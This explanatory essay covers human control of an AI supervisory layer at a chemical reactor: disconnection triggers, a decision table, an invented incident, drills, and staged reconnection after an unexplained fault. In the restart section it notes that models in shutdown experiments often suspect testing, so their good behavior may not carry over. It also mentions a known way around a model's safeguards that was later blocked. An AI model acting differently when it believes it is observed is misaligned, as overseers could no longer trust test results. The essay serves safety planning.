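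Anyone in the control room should be able to disconnect the AI, while the decision to shut down the process stays with the qualified operator and the automatic trip. People elsewhere on the site need a quick way to report danger to that operator. The weakness of this arrangement is that they may see no response to their report. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the driver decides where to stop, because passengers may be safer at the next platform. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London and passengers pulled the alarm. Perez recounts that they saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. A worker who reports danger at a plant needs an answer within seconds, even if the operator has not yet decided what to do.

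Disconnecting the AI is riskier if the plant has come to depend on it. Under the earlier shutdown formula, if disconnection costs $10,000, an operator should disconnect the AI when the chance that it will cause the explosion exceeds about one in 50,000. If a sudden disconnection has a one-in-100 chance of causing the same explosion, the threshold rises to about one in 100, roughly 500 times higher. An operator who suspects the AI would then need much stronger evidence before disconnecting it. In Alhazmi's simulation, the plant always tripped in the dangerous scenarios under basic control alone, so someone who disconnects an AI midway through a recovery should expect at least a trip.

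A plant can also lose an AI system because of a decision made elsewhere. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models on national security grounds. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It finished restoring access on July 1. A plant using either model to run its process would have lost it over a dispute unrelated to the plant.

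If 40 plants used the same model and each had a one-in-100 chance of an accident when the model suddenly became unavailable, there would be about a 33% chance of at least one accident. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorization. These would make a dangerous AI easier to stop, but a missed renewal could disable every plant that relied on them.

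When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it barred new flights immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. A developer or regulator withdrawing an AI could similarly forbid new changes at once while giving plants time to move to conventional control. If the AI is already sending dangerous commands, the plant should disconnect it locally without waiting for that process.

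Regulators can also issue stop orders that are too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another that had the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order against an AI model used at many plants should distinguish plants where the model only gives advice from plants where it changes setpoints.

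California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. To do that, they would have to know which plants use the model and how long each can run without it. The plants would need to give them this information before anyone ordered a shutdown.

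## What should a site settle before an incident, and who may restart it?

An operator with an overheating reactor has no time to work out who may disconnect the AI or whether a manager can overrule a shutdown, so the site has to settle these questions beforehand in a written plan. The plan needs a table of decisions, measurable triggers, a fallback that works without the AI, and a deputy for every role.

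### A table of decisions

The table below is an invented example for the reactor used throughout.

| Decision | Required when | Who may take it alone | Who must know | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the AI | Heat removed and heat produced disagree by 15% for five minutes, or the AI tries to change the feed by more than 5% in total without approval | Anyone in the control room | Shift supervisor | Nobody, until the review in the last row |
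| Stop the process | Two independent signs show that cooling is failing, or the mixture reaches 90 °C for no known reason | Console operator (the trip acts at 100 °C) | Shift supervisor | Nobody, until the restart review |
| Sound the alarm | Fire, gas, or an order to clear the area | Anyone on site | Control room | Incident commander |
| Clear the area | A doubt about cooling lasts five minutes | Console operator or shift supervisor | Everyone within 300 meters | Incident commander, after a headcount |
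| Call the authorities | A release, or no fall in temperature five minutes after a shutdown | Console operator or shift supervisor | Site manager | Nobody, though the caller can update the message |
| Restart the process | A written review is complete | Nobody: a senior operator and a process engineer must agree | Site manager and every shift | Console operator, by stopping again |
| Reconnect the AI | A separate review is complete | Nobody: a senior operator and an engineer from outside production must agree | Every shift and the supplier | Anyone in the control room |

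Each trigger should be something that instruments or a clock can confirm. Limiting the size of each AI change isn't enough, as two of the trips in Alhazmi's simulation showed. An AI that raises the feed by 2% every five minutes raises it by 27% in an hour. In a 2026 study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations by software agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The 5% limit in the table is a cruder version of the same idea.

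The reactor's fallback is the ordinary temperature loop, with the feed and target temperature returned to the last values a person approved. The plant should run this way for a full shift every month or so, so that the crew knows before an emergency whether it works.

Each deputy needs a rule for when to take over. For example, the deputy could take charge without waiting for permission if the shift supervisor doesn't answer the radio within a minute. The Deepwater Horizon's crew waited for an installation manager who had been in the shower. A deputy should not have another job in the same emergency.

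### An illustration: the false cooling reading

In this invented incident, an AI supervisory layer may raise the reactor's feed by 2% every five minutes if it calculates that there is cooling to spare. The calculation multiplies the flow of cooling water by the rise in the water's temperature.

**Minute 0.** The flow meter sticks at 100 cubic meters an hour just as dirt begins to block a strainer in the water line. The real flow starts to fall.

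**Minute 10.** The real flow is down to 75 cubic meters an hour, so the water leaves the reactor at about 28 °C instead of 26 °C. The AI multiplies the larger temperature rise by the false flow and calculates that a third more heat is leaving the reactor. It therefore treats the failing cooling as an improvement, and has now raised the feed by about 4% in two steps.

**At minute 11**, an alarm sounds. A conventional program compares the calculated heat removal with the heat the feed should produce, and the two have differed by more than 15% for five minutes. The mixture is at only 82 °C. The console operator doesn't know whether the flow meter, a thermometer or the reaction is at fault, but the table requires the same first step in every case, so the operator disconnects the AI. The fallback then returns the feed to its earlier rate.

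**At minute 12,** the same alarm requires the crew to clear the area. The shift supervisor sends 20 maintenance workers to a muster point 300 meters away. An outside operator goes to read a pressure gauge in the pump house, which is outside the cleared area.

**At minute 16**, the outside operator radios that the pressure beyond the strainer is half of normal. The mixture has reached 86 °C. The crew now has two independent signs that cooling is failing, so the console operator starts the emergency shutdown. The shutdown closes the feed, keeps the stirrer running and opens an emergency water supply that bypasses the strainer.

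At minute 17, the site manager calls and asks the crew to restart at half rate to finish an order. The supervisor refuses because nobody may restart before a review.

**Minute 20.** The temperature peaks at 89 °C. The workers reach the muster point, but one electrician is missing.

Disconnecting the AI would not have been enough, because the strainer was still clogged. The crew also had to make several judgments themselves. The table set the latest point at which the operator had to stop the process, but the operator could have stopped it at minute 11 instead of waiting for the gauge reading. The temperature began to fall before the crew had to call the authorities, but a supervisor might call anyway if the wind was blowing toward a school. The table also didn't cover whether to send someone to look for the electrician, which depends on whether the temperature keeps falling and where the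 electrician was last seen.

### When events go beyond the plan

Some emergencies will not fit the table, and simulator studies suggest that following a plan too literally can then do harm. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) reviews three studies from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in which working crews operated a full simulator of a nuclear plant.

In one study, five crews from three American plants faced three emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover. The crews that followed the procedures more strictly did worse overall, with delays, avoidable releases and smaller safety margins, and they were not consistently faster. When the reactor lost its usual means of shedding heat, two of the stricter crews relied on emergency water injection for 118 and 137 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three. Both also cooled the reactor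 so quickly that they put its vessel at risk. In another emergency, one crew delayed opening some sampling valves until a condition in the procedure was met, then forgot about them and missed a chance to correct its diagnosis.

The other two studies used Swedish crews from a single plant. In one, radiation monitors failed to reveal a steam generator leak, and nine of 14 crews departed from the written path to reach the right recovery procedure. In the other, which had six crews, about 60% of the decisions that went beyond the procedures helped the plant.

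These results don't show that crews should improvise freely. The researchers designed the American scenarios so that following procedures literally would cause trouble, and five crews is a very small sample. Difficulty may also explain some of the strictness, since Massaiu notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. About four in ten of the Swedish crews' own decisions did not help. Massaiu attributes the poor ones to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves.

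An engineer on shift could fill those gaps, but Massaiu reports that the technical advisers introduced after Three Mile Island often end up helping crews follow procedures instead of analyzing the situation independently. A plan can help by stating each step's purpose, so the crew knows what it still has to achieve when a step doesn't work. Operators could then, on their own, depart from the plan to move the process toward its safe state, but would need a second qualified person's agreement to restore the feed or reduce the cooling.

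### Drills and manual takeover

Massaiu suggests that training contributes to the problem. Simulator sessions usually focus on following procedures correctly during about the first hour of an incident, but the hardest judgments tend to come later, when the written guidance is less detailed. Some drills should therefore run for several hours and include overlapping faults and unreliable instruments.

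Drills also lose value when people know what is coming. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies they regularly practiced. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar training format, but worse and much less consistently when they came unexpectedly. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy with 20 pilots. Those who had trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in a later surprise test than those who had trained with predictable ones.

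Practice in taking over from automation should include working out what is happening as well as operating the controls. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner's group found that the hand-flying skills of 16 airline pilots were mostly intact, even when the pilots seldom practiced them. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. All three studies were small, and an aircraft responds to its controls faster than a reactor does, but operators also have to work out the state of a process that the automation has been running.

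A drill can also show that a manual step is impractical. During its review of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), considered telling pilots to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning. Six of its pilots tried this in simulators over 42 test cases. They eventually reached the breaker, but not while staying properly strapped in and focused on flying, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the warning but created new hazards that the crew did not detect. The FAA decided that pulling the breaker was more dangerous than letting the warning sound.

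At a process plant, the equivalent test is to have the night shift carry out every manual action in the plan, in the required protective equipment, while someone times them. The deputies should sometimes lead. In some drills, a person playing the site manager should press the crew to keep the plant running, and the AI should give plausible but wrong advice.

### What still needs watching after a stop

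A crew can shut down equipment as instructed and still leave it unsafe. At Lac-Mégantic in 2013, firefighters put out the fire on the parked oil train by shutting down its locomotive, and the train began to roll about 59 minutes later, according to a laboratory report by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) explains the delay. Holding the train on the slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The seven hand brakes the engineer had applied provided about 48,600 pounds, a third of that. The locomotives' air brakes provided another 215,500 pounds, but they needed a running engine to maintain their pressure. After the shutdown, the system lost about one pound per square inch of pressure a minute. When the air brakes had weakened to 97,400 pounds, the total fell to 146,000 pounds and the train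 moved.

The engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not reveal that he had set too few. The Board calculated that he needed 18 to 26 hand brakes to hold the train without air brakes. The air also leaked too slowly to trigger an automatic brake, which needed a pressure loss of about three pounds per square inch a minute. Two of the other locomotives could have restarted automatically when the brake pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down for the night.

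Starting another locomotive would have kept the train in place. The railway sent a track foreman with no experience operating locomotives. The traffic controller had that experience and knew no engine was running, but assumed the hand brakes were enough. The railway did not call back an engineer, partly because that would have delayed the next morning's departure. Perez notes that Canada later ordered railways not to leave a locomotive unattended on a main track while coupled to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods.

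For each kind of stop, a site should write down what keeps the equipment safe, how long that will last if its supply fails, which reading would show it weakening, and who will watch that reading. If the example reactor needs six hours of cooling and the backup battery can run the pump for four, someone has to find more power before the battery runs out. The minimum crew must include a person who understands this, and that person should stay until a named replacement takes over.

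An AI's commands can also still run after it is stopped, and Perez points out that cutting its power can destroy the logs needed to reconstruct what happened. Before anyone restarts its server, the crew should revoke the AI's access, check for pending changes to the process, and copy the logs.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

An operator may have to stop a process on weak evidence because waiting is dangerous. Once the process is in a safe state, waiting is much less dangerous, so a restart should require stronger evidence. Suppose each idle day costs $200,000, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that restarting now will cause a $500 million explosion. Spending two more days to reduce that chance to 0.1% would cost $400,000 and lower the expected loss by $4.5 million.

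The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, in October 2018. Nine days later, it ordered pilots to use a revised procedure if the flight software wrongly pushed the nose down. The software stayed in use while Boeing worked on a change, so safety still depended on crews recognizing the fault and responding in time. A second MAX crashed four months after the order.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, March 11, 2019. Europe followed on March 12 and the FAA on March 13, according to Perez. Satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested a link between the two crashes, and the FAA acted on that evidence without waiting for investigators to find the cause.

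The American grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA identified seven safety issues, covering the software, the crews' response, a warning message and maintenance. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and disregard them if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees. The software could now push the nose down only once per event, and no further than pilots could counter with the control column. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of this system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. While checking this, reviewers found a very rare computer fault that would have required pilots to respond promptly, and Boeing added a monitor to stop it.

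An advisory board examined the changes. Its members were specialists from the FAA, NASA, the Air Force and a federal transportation research center who had not worked on the original certification. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped the FAA test the new training with airline pilots. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency approved the design on November 17, 2020, and that its administrator, Steve Dickson, lifted the grounding order the next day.

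Even then, before any aircraft could return to service, airlines had to install the changes and test both sensors on each aircraft, and their pilots had to complete new training. The training included simulator practice in adjusting the tail by hand, which the second crew had been unable to do. An early evaluation in 2019 had concluded that ground training would be enough, but the software then changed several times, and the regulators had to evaluate the training again.

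The FAA had approved the original design, so its account of its own thoroughness deserves some caution. Some members of the advisory board were FAA employees. The foreign regulators were a stronger check because each could keep the aircraft grounded in its own country, whatever the FAA decided.

### Restarting an AI whose fault nobody can explain

After the invented incident, the site can clean the strainer, replace the flow meter and restart the reactor under conventional control once the review is complete. Reconnecting the AI is harder to justify. Engineers know it acted on a false reading, but they may not be able to find out why it kept raising the feed as the mixture warmed. If they ask the model, its answer may not describe what caused the decision.

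Perez found that none of the 40 AI laws, standards and policies in the survey says who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval before an AI restores service, but the person approving still needs evidence to decide. There is one informal precedent. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, and before it finished restoring them, it trained a filter to block a known way around their safeguards and the government checked the fix. Access then returned in stages. That fault was easier to test for because someone had already demonstrated it.

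Repeating the incident in a simulator can help show whether a fix worked if the fault recurs often. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that their fix worked, and that an unfixed AI would make the mistake in one run out of 20. After 60 clean runs, the chance that the fault remains falls from 50% to about 4%. But if an unfixed AI would make the mistake in only one run out of 1,000, that chance is still about 49% after 60 clean runs. Perez also notes that models in shutdown experiments often suspect they are being tested, so good behavior in a simulator may not carry over to the plant.

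Regulators have allowed a machine back into service without knowing exactly why it failed. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents and let it fly again once airlines had modified the battery system. Investigators still did not know what had made the batteries overheat, so Boeing concentrated on containing any further failure. It added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vented smoke overboard. A year later, a cell overheated in a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the failure did not spread to the other cells.

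Engineers can treat the AI the same way by assuming it will make the worst changes its permissions allow. For the reactor, they would calculate what happens if the AI raises the feed by the full 5% while the cooling is failing and the flow meter is wrong. If the conventional controls and the trip can still bring the reactor to a safe state, the site can accept some uncertainty about the model's reasoning. If not, the site should reduce the AI's permissions until they can. Engineers also have to test the controls and the trip, because the argument depends on them working.

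The AI should then return in stages. At first it might only give advice, while engineers feed it false readings and compare its proposals with what the crew would have done. Later it could make changes that an operator approves, and eventually small changes without approval. Each stage needs a pass mark set in advance, and a serious mistake should send the AI back to the first stage. A new version of the model should also start at the first stage, because the earlier test results came from a different system.

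The site should also decide what must be working before the AI may run. Airlines could once fly a 737 MAX with one of its two flight control computers out of service, but the FAA now requires both to be working. The reactor's AI should likewise stay disconnected whenever the second flow meter or the heat-balance program is out of service. The supplier can provide evidence for the review, but people who neither sell the AI nor earn bonuses that depend on the extra production should give the final approval.
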